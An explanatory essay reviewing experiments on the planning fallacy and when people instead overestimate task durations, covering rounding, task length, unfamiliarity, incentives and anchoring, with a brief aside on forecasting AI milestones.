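# When people overestimate task durations: the limits of the planning fallacy

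## What the planning fallacy says, and what would count as its reverse

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a task to take less time than it does, despite knowing that similar tasks took longer than planned. It occurs in student essays, home repairs and large construction projects. In some experiments people make the reverse error and expect a task to take longer than it does, but the planning fallacy is common enough that people often treat it as a rule about all time estimates. Anyone who wants to correct a forecast has to know which error to expect. This also applies to forecasts of when AI systems will reach a particular achievement, though it is far from obvious that findings about essays apply to those forecasts.

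The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. Most later authors cite the version they published under the same title in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even after long experience of missed schedules. Wishful thinking may explain some of this, but the error often occurs even when underestimating carries a penalty, so they looked for a cause in how people reason.

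The planning fallacy means underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have run late. Someone who guesses too low about a task unlike any they have done before has underestimated, but hasn't committed the fallacy, because they have no record of late finishes to disregard. An experiment that records only estimates and actual times can show underestimation or overestimation, but not what the person knew about earlier tasks.

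### The students and their theses

Large construction projects make poor evidence for a claim about psychology, since their promoters may quote an early date on purpose, to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied ordinary tasks instead. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis course and asked each one when the thesis would be ready to submit. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days from the date of the call, and they took 55.5. (Both averages cover the 33 students who finished. The other four had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was wider.)

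Only 29.7% of the students finished by their own best estimate. The researchers had also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only 48.7% finished by that date. Although most of the best estimates were too short, students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

Buehler and colleagues also tested whether students believe their own forecasts and whether the bias extends beyond theses to everyday projects, such as writing a lab report or fixing a bicycle. The 104 students in this study predicted 5.8 days for school projects and took 10.7; for other projects they predicted 5.0 and took 9.2. They felt 74% certain, on average, of finishing the school projects in time, but finished 37% of them in time. Telling some of the students that the researchers would check their accuracy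 did not change the bias.

### Inside and outside views

The explanation that Kahneman and Tversky offered depends on a distinction between singular and distributional information. Singular information concerns the case at hand: for a thesis, the topic, the chapters still to write, the free evenings next month. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how long theses usually take from this stage. A person who predicts from a plan of the task at hand takes what psychologists now call the inside view. A person who predicts from how long similar tasks took takes the outside view. (Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach.)

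The inside view gives short estimates partly because small risks add up. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays good. If there are ten such possible mishaps, independent of each other and each with a 5% chance, the probability of avoiding them all is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. A builder who plans for a smooth run therefore has about a 40% chance of being late, even though each mishap looks negligible. Adding a safety margin helps less than one might hope, because people tend to start from their first estimate and adjust it too little. Imagined futures also tend to be idealized and oversimplified, according to *On the psychology of self-prediction*, so the builder may never consider many of the ten mishaps.

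Do people really reason this way? Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average 74% of a student's thoughts concerned the future, almost all of them plans for getting the work done. Past experience took up 7% and possible obstacles 3%. That fits the inside view, but it doesn't show that the inside view caused the error: students who finished by the predicted time had not mentioned their past significantly more often than students who finished late. (So few mentioned it at all that the comparison had little chance of finding a difference.)

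A further experiment came closer to testing cause. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline either one or two weeks away. Students who received no prompting predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first recalled their earlier assignments did little better, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group recalled earlier assignments and then wrote a scenario in which they finished this one at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their average bias disappeared because misses in both directions cancelled out, but their predictions were no more accurate. The average miss was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the students without prompting.

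In this experiment, taking the outside view would also have produced inaccurate forecasts. The students said that they typically finished assignments about a day before the deadline. Had they based their forecasts on that record, they would have been far too pessimistic, because on average they finished the one-week version after 4.3 days and the two-week version after 9.1. Buehler and colleagues also asked other people to predict when these students would finish, and they overestimated the time. So overestimation has been part of this literature almost from the start, at least for other people's tasks.

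### Hours of work and days on the calendar

The tutorial needed about an hour of work, yet the unprompted students missed their predicted finish by more than a day on average. Misjudging the length of the work can't plausibly explain an error that large, so they must have misjudged how much time would pass while they weren't working on it.

Task duration is the time a person spends working on a task, excluding gaps between sessions. Completion time is when the person finishes, which also depends on delays, interruptions and late starts. A person can overestimate one and underestimate the other. For example, an analyst planning a report on Monday morning expects ten hours of work and promises the report for Wednesday evening. The writing takes only eight hours, but a colleague falls ill, meetings fill Tuesday, and she hands the report in on Friday evening. She overestimated the task duration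 by two hours but underestimated the completion time by two days, so whether the report "took longer than expected" depends on which measure is meant.

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, asked people on an online job marketplace to choose a project with a firm deadline in the next two weeks, and to predict both when they would finish and how many hours they would work. The 125 participants who finished had expected to be done 3.25 days before the deadline but were done 2.15 days before it. They also started later than they had intended. But their forecasts of working time were almost exactly right on average, at 17.39 hours compared with the 17.31 they worked.

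One group, 38 people who had planned in whatever order they liked, shows the same pattern as the analyst. They predicted 24.1 hours, worked 20.5, and finished 1.2 days later than they had said. The gap in hours could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation of individual errors was 21 hours.

Timing people at a desk measures task duration, whereas the thesis study measured completion time. A reverse of the planning fallacy in one quantity is not evidence of a reverse in the other, so the thesis result would still stand if people overestimated how long the desk task takes.

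### Measuring the error

Ten minutes is a large error on a five-minute task and a trivial one on a week's work. To compare tasks of different lengths, researchers can divide the estimate by the actual time and take the logarithm:

log ratio = log₁₀(estimated time ÷ actual time)

The log ratio is negative for an underestimate, zero for a correct estimate and positive for an overestimate. If someone predicts 20 minutes and takes 11, the ratio is 1.82 and the log ratio is +0.26. If they predict 10 minutes and take 13.5, the ratio is 0.74 and the log ratio is −0.13. The base of the logarithm only changes the scale. The analyst predicted ten hours of work and took eight, which gives a log ratio of +0.10, but predicted three days and took five, which gives −0.22.

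Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes doubling and halving count as errors of equal size. Suppose two people face a ten-minute task, and one guesses 20 minutes while the other guesses 5. Their plain ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, as if the pair overestimated by a quarter. Their log ratios are +0.30 and −0.30, which average zero.

There is also a choice of how to summarize a group's errors, which is difficult because they are rarely symmetrical. Buehler and colleagues noted that many of the thesis students' best estimates were within five or ten days of the actual completion time, but a long tail of students finished very late and almost nobody finished much earlier than predicted. That tail accounts for much of the average miss of 21.6 days.

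Most people in a group can overestimate how long a task will take even when the group's average prediction is too low. In a made-up example, five people each predict ten days. Three take nine days, one takes ten and one takes forty. Three of the five overestimated, but the average time was 15.4 days.

| Summary | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean actual time | 15.4 days, against 10 predicted | underestimation |
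| Median actual time | 9 days, against 10 predicted | overestimation |
| Share who finished sooner than predicted | 3 of 5 | overestimation |
| Mean log ratio | −0.09 | mild underestimation |

All of these figures are correct. The mean matters to someone who pays for all five projects, while the median and the share describe the typical person. The logarithm reduces the influence of the forty-day project but doesn't remove it. Anyone who claims that the planning fallacy reverses therefore has to say which statistic shows it, and the claim is most convincing when the mean log ratio, the medians and the share of people all indicate overestimation. A claim that the error disappears is weaker because it requires only an average log ratio near zero, which can occur even when there are large errors in both directions, as with the tutorial.

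### When forecasters "underestimate" a milestone

In AI forecasting, a milestone is a stated AI achievement with a test of whether it has happened, such as a benchmark score or the automation of an occupation. In everyday talk, "underestimate" is ambiguous for milestones in a way that it isn't for theses. Suppose a panel of experts expects a milestone in ten years and it arrives in six. Commentators will say that the panel underestimated AI, meaning its progress, but the panel overestimated the time needed, with a log ratio of +0.22. If the milestone had taken fifteen years, the panel would have underestimated the time and overestimated progress.

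Here "underestimate" and "overestimate" always refer to time. A milestone arrives later than forecast if forecasters underestimate the time it needs, as the thesis did, and sooner if they overestimate it.

A milestone date is a completion time, so it includes the dead ends and the months when nobody works on the problem. Unlike with a thesis date, it is hard to guess in advance whether the forecast will be too early or too late. Kahneman and Tversky gave a similar forecast, the date of an effective cure for leukemia, as an example of a problem with little or no distributional information. Forecasters of such dates have to rely on singular information, and if that means imagining a plan and its success, their forecasts will probably be too early. But people who forecast AI milestones are often not the people who will do the work, so they are more like the observers of the tutorial students,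 whose forecasts were too late.

The average also left out the four students who had still not submitted when the records ended, which made the group look more punctual than it was. A tally of achieved milestones has the same problem, because it leaves out milestones that are overdue and still unmet.

### Where researchers have claimed a reversal

The claims concern short tasks, unfamiliar tasks, and tasks that people estimate in parts. Strikes and late deliveries seldom interrupt a job of a few minutes, so such mishaps give little reason to expect people to underestimate short tasks.

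Unfamiliar tasks are a better test because the theories make different predictions about them. Kahneman and Tversky held that people neglect past outcomes even more when a problem seems unique, which suggests worse underestimation for novel work. The memory-bias account holds that people predict short durations because they remember past durations as shorter than they were. This suggests less underestimation for novel work, because a person with no memory of a task has no shortened memory to rely on.

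A person can list the steps of a task before giving one estimate for the whole, which is called unpacking, or estimate each step separately and add up the results. Researchers have reported that the sum of the separate estimates is larger than a single estimate for the whole task. This is called the segmentation effect. Kahneman and Tversky associated breaking a total into components with the inside view, so on their account more detail doesn't necessarily make a forecast more realistic. But listing the steps can also remind the forecaster of work they would otherwise have left out. Whether including that work corrects the estimate or makes it longer than the true time depends on how short the estimate was to begin with.

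## Experiments that vary the length of the task

If mishaps cause people to underestimate how long tasks take, people should underestimate long tasks more often than short ones. Published studies seem to fit this prediction. In a 2005 review, the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie collected 35 comparisons of predicted and actual time from fourteen studies and concluded that people typically predict too little time. In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, Forsyth and Burt (2006) sorted the same comparisons by task length.

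| Actual length | Comparisons | Underestimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| 2.4 to 16.8 hours | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 to 55.5 days | 13 | 11 | 85% |

The underestimates add up to 24, but Forsyth and Burt report 25. If the missing one belongs in the first row, that row's share rises to 61%. The first row also includes a computer stand that took people 70.5 minutes to assemble. These slips don't matter much, since short tasks would still have the lowest share of underestimates.

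A more serious problem is that ten of the 18 short comparisons come from a single paper, Burt and Kemp (1994), in which people predicted how long ten tasks would take. The median predictions ranged from 2 to 15 minutes, and seven were too long. Those seven are nearly all of the overestimates in the first row. In the other papers, people underestimated at least seven of the eight short tasks, including making origami (8 minutes, with a median prediction of 6) and proofreading an essay (5.8 minutes, with a mean prediction of 5). So the overestimation might be peculiar to Burt and Kemp's tasks or methods. The counts are also small. Even if the comparisons were independent, a gap like that between 10 of 18 and 11 of 13 would arise by chance about one time in eight, by Fisher's exact test.

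The rows also measure different things. *Time Management and Time Estimation* points out that Burt and Kemp's overestimates concerned minutes, while the thesis students' underestimates concerned days or weeks. But the minutes were task durations and the days or weeks were completion times. Wiese and colleagues note that people who underestimate completion times don't necessarily underestimate task durations. The recount therefore can't separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of asking for a completion date. Separating them requires experiments that vary the length of a task and time people while they do it.

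### Where overestimation turns into underestimation

Psychologists had reason to expect that people in such experiments would overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. In 1868 the physiologist Karl Vierordt published measurements of how accurately people reproduce brief intervals. One of his tables covers 1,104 trials with 22 intervals, from under a quarter of a second to over eight seconds. Reproductions of the short intervals were too long, and those of the long intervals were too short. The error vanished at an "indifference point" in between. This pattern became known as Vierordt's law.

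Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, tested whether the law extends to tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, and whether it holds for predictions as well as memories. In both, people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks that took less than about two minutes and underestimate the duration of longer ones. If two minutes were the general boundary, the reversal would have little practical use, since few people schedule tasks that short.

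A later experiment from the same research group puts the boundary higher. In *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012) paired up 216 students and tossed a coin to decide which student in each pair would do a task while the other watched. The worker either counted 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten or circled the spelling errors in a one-page story. Both students took off their watches and privately wrote down how long the task would take the worker or, in other pairs, how long it had just taken. The table gives the medians in minutes.

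| Task | When asked | Worker's estimate | Observer's estimate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paper | before | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Counting paper | after | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Checking spelling | before | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Checking spelling | after | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Of the workers who predicted their own time, 83% allowed too little for counting paper and 78% allowed too much for checking spelling, so a few extreme guesses don't explain this result. The mean log ratios show the same pattern. For the counting task, memories were more accurate than predictions, but they erred in the same direction.

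Roy and colleagues also fitted a line through everyone's results. For predictions it was

log ratio = 0.43 − 0.08 × actual minutes,

which crosses zero at about 5.4 minutes. For memories it was 0.14 − 0.02 × actual minutes, which crosses zero at about 7. (The slope of the second line is so shallow that rounding alone leaves the crossing anywhere between about 5 and 10 minutes.) These lines are weaker evidence than they look. Counting paper is simple and checking spelling is more complex, so length was not the only difference between the tasks, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the slope may also come from sorting people by how long they happened to take.

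Their second experiment tested only memory. Students gave a short speech on why it is important to go to college, and the speakers and their observers then estimated how long it had lasted. The median speech took 35 seconds and the median estimate was 60 seconds. Vierordt's law predicts that people will overestimate such a short task. But the speeches varied a good deal in length, and people overestimated the longer ones by about the same proportion as the shorter ones.

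Researchers at Carleton University used much longer tasks. They had 292 students hold four letters or digits in mind, look for any of them in a display that followed, and repeat this every six seconds for either 8 or 58 minutes. Everyone estimated the duration afterwards, so the study tested memory rather than prediction, although half of the students knew from the start that they had to keep track of time. The average estimate was 1.33 times the true length for the 8-minute task and 0.73 times for the 58-minute task. Making the search harder had no effect on the estimates. Students who knew about the question in advance overestimated the 8-minute task slightly more, with an average ratio of 1.40 compared with 1.29 for the others. Tobin and Grondin found a similar pattern in 2009, with average ratios of 1.44 for 8 minutes and 0.80 for 24 minutes.

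Students in California remembered 6.6 minutes of counting paper as 6, while students in Canada remembered 8 minutes of searching as more than 10. A fixed boundary, at two minutes or any other length, seems unlikely to fit both results. Vierordt's own boundary was below eight seconds. Whether a duration counts as short seems to depend on what else a person has in mind. The Canadian students had heard that the task would last no more than 90 minutes, so a student who had lost track of time and guessed towards the middle of that range would overestimate 8 minutes and underestimate 58.

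In *The effects of prior experience on estimating the duration of simple tasks*, Thomas, Handley and Newstead (2004) found that whether people overestimated or underestimated how long a task would take depended on the length of the task they had just completed. An experimenter may therefore be able to turn overestimation into underestimation by changing only the earlier task.

### Answers in multiples of five

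Forsyth and Burt proposed an explanation for the overestimates that doesn't require people to misperceive or misremember time. On their account, people predicting a task's length first decide what kind of task it is, such as proofreading or a trip to the shop, then recall roughly how long that kind of task takes, and finally give that estimate as a round number, which for short tasks is a multiple of five minutes.

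Rounding, the last step, produces an error even when the earlier steps are accurate. Someone who knows that a task takes about 3 minutes will say 5, the nearest multiple of five. Someone who knows that it takes 1 or 2 minutes will also say 5, because nobody answers "zero". Above five minutes, rounding can go either way, and its effect shrinks as tasks get longer.

| True time | Rounded answer | Log ratio |
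|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | +0.70 |
| 3 minutes | 5 minutes | +0.22 |
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | +0.10 |
| 7 minutes | 5 minutes | −0.15 |
| 8 minutes | 10 minutes | +0.10 |
| 33 minutes | 35 minutes | +0.03 |

Rounding could explain why people overestimate very short tasks, but not why they underestimate long ones. Forsyth and Burt suggest that interruptions cause the underestimates, because longer tasks have more of them and people find it hard to allow for them.

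People do round their estimates. In a 1976 study by Konečni and Ebbesen, drivers queuing for petrol had expected to wait about 19 minutes on average and waited 28.8. None of the drivers had answered 19; they gave only five different answers, and about three quarters of them chose a multiple of five. Rounding can't have caused the error in this case, since 28.8 is much closer to 30 than to 20. Half of the ten medians in Burt and Kemp's data are also multiples of five.

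To test the account, Forsyth and Burt had 40 students plan and then carry out six small office tasks. The students believed the study was about job satisfaction. They wrote the tasks and the time they expected each to take on a blank planning sheet, and a researcher behind a partition timed their work. Each student planned three of the tasks separately and the other three as a set, so the figures below, in minutes, come from 20 students per task.

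| Task | Mean actual time | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Share who overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put 20 job applications in order | 3.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 95% |
| Phone for a report on four rivers | 3.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Deliver eight letters | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 100% |
| Buy a candy bar | 4.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Proofread three pages | 7.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Subtract five bills from a balance | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 45% |

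Of all the estimates, 73% were round numbers, and just over half were either 5 or 10 minutes. Overestimation was strongest in the tasks of less than five minutes, as the rounding account predicts. For the two 7-minute tasks, the most common answer was 5 minutes, so a smaller share of people overestimated. On the bills, the typical student allowed too little time, although the mean estimate was a minute too long.

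But rounding can't account for the size of the errors. If everyone had known the average time of each task and rounded it to the nearest five minutes, the errors on the six tasks would have cancelled almost exactly. Always rounding up would have added about 10 minutes in total, but the students overestimated by about 16. The clearest case is the river report, which took 3.9 minutes. Rounding would have given 5, but the average student allowed 9.1. Forsyth and Burt mention another reason for long estimates, taken from Burt and Kemp: overestimating is safe, because a person who allows plenty of time finishes on schedule and looks reliable. That seems likely to have mattered here, since these students were writing a schedule they would have to keep.

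Rounding could explain the results of the paper-counting experiment. The students who predicted their own time gave median estimates of 5.0 minutes for counting paper and 5.5 for checking spelling. If many of them rounded to "about five minutes" for both tasks, they would overestimate a 4-minute task and underestimate a 7-minute one, even without any tendency to treat short and long tasks differently.

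### Longer versions of the same tasks

Forsyth and Burt repeated the experiment with 40 other students and tasks of roughly 20 to 35 minutes. Three were enlarged versions of earlier tasks, which test the effect of length more cleanly than a comparison between different kinds of task. Proofreading went from 3 pages to 13, the bills from 5 to 20, and the job applications from 20 to 100 (the students now had to sort them by year first).

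| Task | Short version: estimate and actual | Ratio | Long version: estimate and actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 8.3 and 7.0 | 1.19 | 23.7 and 24.5 | 0.97 |
| Bills | 8.0 and 7.0 | 1.14 | 22.6 and 22.2 | 1.02 |
| Job applications | 6.5 and 3.1 | 2.10 | 25.8 and 18.7 | 1.38 |

In all three cases the overestimation shrank as the task grew, which supports the claim that length matters, but it barely turned into underestimation. Students were almost exactly right about two of the long tasks and allowed too much time for the third. Among the other three long tasks, they allowed about 6 minutes too many for a written report, 5 too few for looking up phone numbers, and nearly the right time for collecting subscription details in the library. Overall, then, students planning their own work did not underestimate tasks of around half an hour, even though these were many times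 longer than the two-minute boundary in Roy and Christenfeld's results.

### One estimate for several tasks

If people round each estimate, making fewer estimates should reduce the total error. Suppose three tasks take 3, 4 and 4 minutes. Someone who rounds each to 5 minutes will allow 15 minutes for 11 minutes of work. Someone who treats them as a single job will round 11 minutes to 10 and be off by one minute. For this reason, Forsyth and Burt had each student plan three of the tasks as a set. Half the students planned these tasks together, while the other half planned the same tasks separately, and the 2 halves swapped methods for the remaining tasks.

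| Set of three tasks | Planned separately: total estimate and actual time | Planned together: estimate and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Short: proofreading, letters, rivers | 24.1 and 15.1 | 16.1 and 14.5 |
| Short: bills, candy bar, applications | 22.1 and 12.1 | 17.9 and 12.8 |
| Long: proofreading, report, phone numbers | 77.3 and 77.5 | 59.6 and 85.5 |
| Long: bills, applications, library | 84.7 and 76.6 | 59.0 and 71.6 |

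For the first set of short tasks, planning them together cut the average error from 8.9 minutes to 1.5. For the second set, it cut the error by less, and the drop in the estimates could be due to chance (p = 0.25). Something is also wrong with the 12.1 minutes in that row, because the average times for the three separate tasks add up to 14.8. Using 14.8 instead reduces the average error of the students who planned separately from 10 minutes to about 7, so the benefit of grouping looks even smaller.

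With the long tasks, grouping made estimates less accurate. When students planned the first set task by task, their average estimate was within a minute of the time taken. Students who gave one estimate for the whole set fell 26 minutes short on average, and only 5% of them allowed too much time. Grouping lowered the estimates in both experiments, but it improved accuracy only for the short tasks. The paper's abstract describes the outcomes for long and short tasks as similar, which is true of the estimates but not of their accuracy.

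Grouping therefore lowers estimates, which helps only if they were too high to begin with. Rounding to the nearest five minutes can't lower an estimate by 18 or 26 minutes, as happened with the long sets. Rounding to the hour might, and 60 minutes was the median and the most common answer for both long sets. Interruptions don't explain why the students overran, since this was a controlled experiment and nobody interrupted them.

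Each set can also be treated as a single, longer task. Students who gave one estimate for a set allowed too much time on average when it lasted about a quarter of an hour and too little when it lasted well over an hour. The separate half-hour tasks did not show this reversal. According to Elizabethtown College, the psychologists Michael Roy and Tatem Burns found a similar mismatch in an online study, in which participants often overestimated the time for single activities, such as listening to a song or filling out a survey, but underestimated the total.

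### Wanting to finish quickly

People may also be more eager to finish long tasks than short ones. A student longs to finish a thesis, but hardly anyone minds whether checking a page for spelling errors takes four minutes or six. If wishful thinking shortens predictions, it would then shorten them more for long tasks, and motive would explain part of the effect of length.

Money can make people want to finish a short task quickly. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) asked people to predict how long they would take to solve word puzzles, and offered only some of them an incentive to be fast. The 2005 review averaged the two groups together, but Forsyth and Burt looked at the people without the incentive and found that they had overestimated. Whether this experiment supports or contradicts the planning fallacy therefore depends on which group is considered.

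An incentive for speed can affect the work as well as the forecast. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, MacDonald (1995) had people solve two timed sets of anagrams and predict their time on a third. Some could win a prize for finishing quickly, some for predicting accurately, some for both, and some for neither. In the second of two experiments, the speed prize led people to predict shorter times, but they also worked faster, so their forecasts were not simply wishful. They tended to discount their earlier times and expect to improve, whereas people offered the accuracy prize more often averaged them. In the first experiment, though, the accuracy prize made forecasts more optimistic relative to the outcome, largely because people offered it took longer over the anagrams.

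In other cases, the wish to finish early affected only the forecast. MacDonald describes an experiment by Byram in which people with a cash incentive to finish early predicted shorter times but finished no sooner than the rest. Roy and colleagues mention a similar finding that people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier filing dates than people who did not, but filed no earlier.

The paper-counting experiment, which paired student workers with observers, shows that motive can't fully explain the bias. The observers had no work to do and no performance to be proud of, yet their estimates were biased in the same direction as the workers' and by about as much (p = 0.91 for the difference). If workers had allowed too little time for counting paper because they wanted to finish it or look quick, the observers should have allowed more. But the tasks were dull and little depended on them,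 so the result doesn't rule out a larger role for wishes when someone badly wants a project to end.

### Asking how much instead of how long

In all of the experiments so far, participants estimated how long a fixed amount of work would take. In *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes* (2011), Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen also asked how much work participants could do in a fixed amount of time, and with that question the usual pattern reversed.

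*Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed or time* (Fradera, 2011) describes an experiment in which students imagined that they had read an excerpt from a book. Some estimated how long it had taken them to read either 2 or 32 pages, and others estimated how many pages they had read in either 3 or 48 minutes. Dividing pages by minutes turns every answer into a reading speed, so the two kinds of estimate can be compared. The time estimates implied a faster speed for 32 pages than for 2, whereas the page estimates implied a faster speed for 3 minutes than for 48.

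The paper's title suggests how this can happen. A reader who expects to need 5 minutes for two pages is assuming a speed of 0.4 pages a minute, while one who expects to read four pages in 5 minutes is assuming 0.8. Suppose the true speed is 0.6. Two pages then take 3.3 minutes, so the first reader has overestimated the time, with a log ratio of +0.18. The second reader will finish only three pages in 5 minutes, so an estimate of four is also too high. But four pages take 6.7 minutes, so this reader has underestimated the time, with a log ratio of −0.12. Both readers overestimated a small quantity, minutes for the first and pages for the second, but only the first error looks like an overestimate of time.

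Halkjelsvik and colleagues suggest that this is a general tendency to judge small amounts of any kind as too large relative to big ones. If so, overestimation of short tasks has less to do with tasks than with the size of the number people are asked to estimate. The students' two sets of answers contradict each other, but they don't show which question gives the more accurate forecast, because nobody read anything.

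The evidence from professionals is mixed. The researchers gave 94 IT professionals a description of a real, completed software project, divided into ten components. When asked how long a hypothetical developer would need, the professionals gave estimates that implied about the same productivity for two components as for five. When asked how much the developer would deliver, they expected more work per hour in a 20-hour period than in a 100-hour one. Overall, their estimates were too optimistic compared with the project's actual results, and those for the 20-hour period were the most optimistic. Fradera concludes that a team that releases software in quick succession may promise too much for each release, and should check its promises by estimating how long the separate pieces will take.

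## Experiments with unfamiliar tasks

Almost everyone has proofread a page or delivered a letter, so people can use memories of similar tasks to estimate how long these will take. They have no such memories of unfamiliar tasks, for which the two main explanations of the planning fallacy lead to different predictions.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation implies that people will underestimate the duration of unfamiliar tasks the most, while the memory-bias account implies that they will have one less reason to underestimate it. But the memory-bias account doesn't imply that they will overestimate it, because their errors might fall in both directions. If people do overestimate how long unfamiliar tasks take, that would therefore be evidence against Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, but it would still need a separate explanation.

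### Three paper rabbits

Roy and Christenfeld (2007) tested these predictions in two experiments. In the first, 45 students in San Diego each made three origami rabbits. They got diagrams, a finished rabbit, three sheets of paper, scissors and a pen. The experimenter asked them to take off their watches and rings, supposedly because they would be working with their hands, and then timed them in secret. The task was unfamiliar to most of them, judging by 99 other students from the same pool, 77% of whom had little or no experience of origami.

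About half of the students estimated the time after looking over the instructions, and the rest after finishing the third rabbit. Estimates and times are medians, in minutes.

| When asked | Students | Estimate | Actual time | Mean log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before making the rabbits | 23 | 20.0 | 11.0 | +0.10 |
| After making the rabbits | 22 | 10.0 | 13.5 | −0.15 |

Neither error is likely to be due to chance. Students who had seen only the instructions overestimated how long the job would take, which is the opposite of what Kahneman and Tversky's explanation implies. Students who had just made the rabbits remembered the job as shorter than it was.

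The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The medians suggest the typical student overestimated by about 80%, but a mean log ratio of +0.10 corresponds to only about 25%. Medians and means can differ, but a gap this wide is odd, especially since the two measures agree for the students who looked back.

### After one, three or nine rabbits

If unfamiliarity caused the overestimation, practice should remove it. In the second experiment, 544 students made one, three or nine rabbits. One group then estimated how long this had taken. The other group predicted how long three more would take, then made them. Some students in each group answered at once, while others first spent ten minutes reading speeches and rating pictures.

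| Rabbits made first | Median time for these | Median time for three more | Average miss of the predictions | Mean log ratio, memories and predictions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.1 min | 5.5 min | 2.9 min | +0.03 |
| Three | 9.1 min | 4.6 min | 1.9 min | −0.04 |
| Nine | 18.0 min | 3.5 min | 1.4 min | −0.11 |

With practice, the students went from slightly overestimating how long the task would take to underestimating it. Their predictions also became more consistent, with the average error falling by half. Roy and Christenfeld conclude that experts may be more consistent than novices but also more biased. But the error shrank partly because the task took less time with practice. As a share of the time that three more rabbits took, the average error fell from about 53% after one rabbit to 41% after three, and then hardly changed.

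For the students who looked back, practice and duration varied together. Those who had made nine rabbits were judging 18 minutes, and those who had made one were judging 4, so the usual effect of task length could have produced the same shift. The predictions are better evidence, because everyone predicted the same job. Practice also made that job shorter, which should have pushed the students towards overestimation, yet they moved the other way. (Roy and Christenfeld found no sign that practice affected memories and predictions differently.)

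The ten-minute delay made underestimation slightly worse, moving the mean log ratio from −0.02 to −0.05. Practice explained about ten times as much of the variation in errors as the delay did, and Roy and Christenfeld doubt that an effect this small matters in practice.

They regard the experiment as support for the memory-bias account, partly because students who had made three rabbits slightly underestimated both how long those had taken and how long three more would take, with mean log ratios of −0.06 and −0.03. But the students can't simply have repeated their memories. The first three rabbits took about nine minutes, and a log ratio of −0.06 means that students remembered them as taking roughly eight. Their predictions for three more averaged only a little over four. The students evidently expected to work about twice as fast, and they were nearly right. The similar errors therefore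 don't show that biased memory made the predictions too short. The students may instead have expected too much improvement, a possibility that Roy and Christenfeld also raise.

### Music, mobile phones and T-shirts

Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne (1998) had already found a similar effect of practice in *The role of learning in remembered duration*, which studied people as they learned new skills. According to Roy and Christenfeld, people in one of the experiments tended to overestimate how long a piece of music would take to play when it was new to them, and underestimate it when they knew it very well. In another experiment, people learned a software package or built a model car one, three or five times, and then judged how long the task had taken. Music has an advantage over origami as a test because a player can speed up only so much before the piece sounds wrong, so expected improvement is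 a less likely cause of underestimation.

Experts also misjudge how long a task will take other people. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would need to learn mobile phone tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, reports that the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the beginners' time. Hinds also tried to correct the experts' predictions, for example by asking them to recall their own first attempts. Roy and Christenfeld list her methods among several that mostly failed to make predictions more accurate.

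The origami students were new to the task they were predicting, whereas Hinds's experts knew their task well and predicted how long beginners would take. An expert who recalls only practised performance will underestimate how long a beginner needs, even if the expert remembers durations perfectly. Her result therefore supports the claim that experience is associated with underestimation, but it isn't direct evidence that people remember tasks as shorter than they were.

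In an experiment on folding T-shirts, by contrast, people underestimated how long an unfamiliar task would take. *Consumers underpredict their ability to learn new products* (BYU News) describes how they heard instructions for a new way of folding a shirt and predicted they would be much faster than they were. After a short try, they became too pessimistic about both their current speed and how much they would improve. *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports this pessimism across six experiments and attributes it to people's failure to foresee how quickly slow, deliberate effort becomes automatic.

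The T-shirt folders first underestimated how long the task would take and later overestimated it, while the origami students did the reverse. One possible reason is that folding a shirt doesn't seem like a new task. People know how long the ordinary way takes and may have started from that figure. The origami students also had diagrams and a finished rabbit in front of them, which may have made the difficulty easier to see than spoken instructions did. Neither experiment tested these differences, but the results suggest that estimates depend partly on what familiar task, if any, an unfamiliar one brings to mind.

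### Anchoring on the previous task

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. A simple way to write this for time estimates is

estimate = anchor + k × (unanchored estimate − anchor),

where k is between 0 and 1, and a smaller k means less adjustment. Suppose someone would normally allow 10 minutes for a task, and k is 0.7. If they have just finished a job of half a minute, they will allow about 7 minutes. If they have just finished one of 20 minutes, they will allow 13. The same person will therefore underestimate a ten-minute task in one case and overestimate it in the other.

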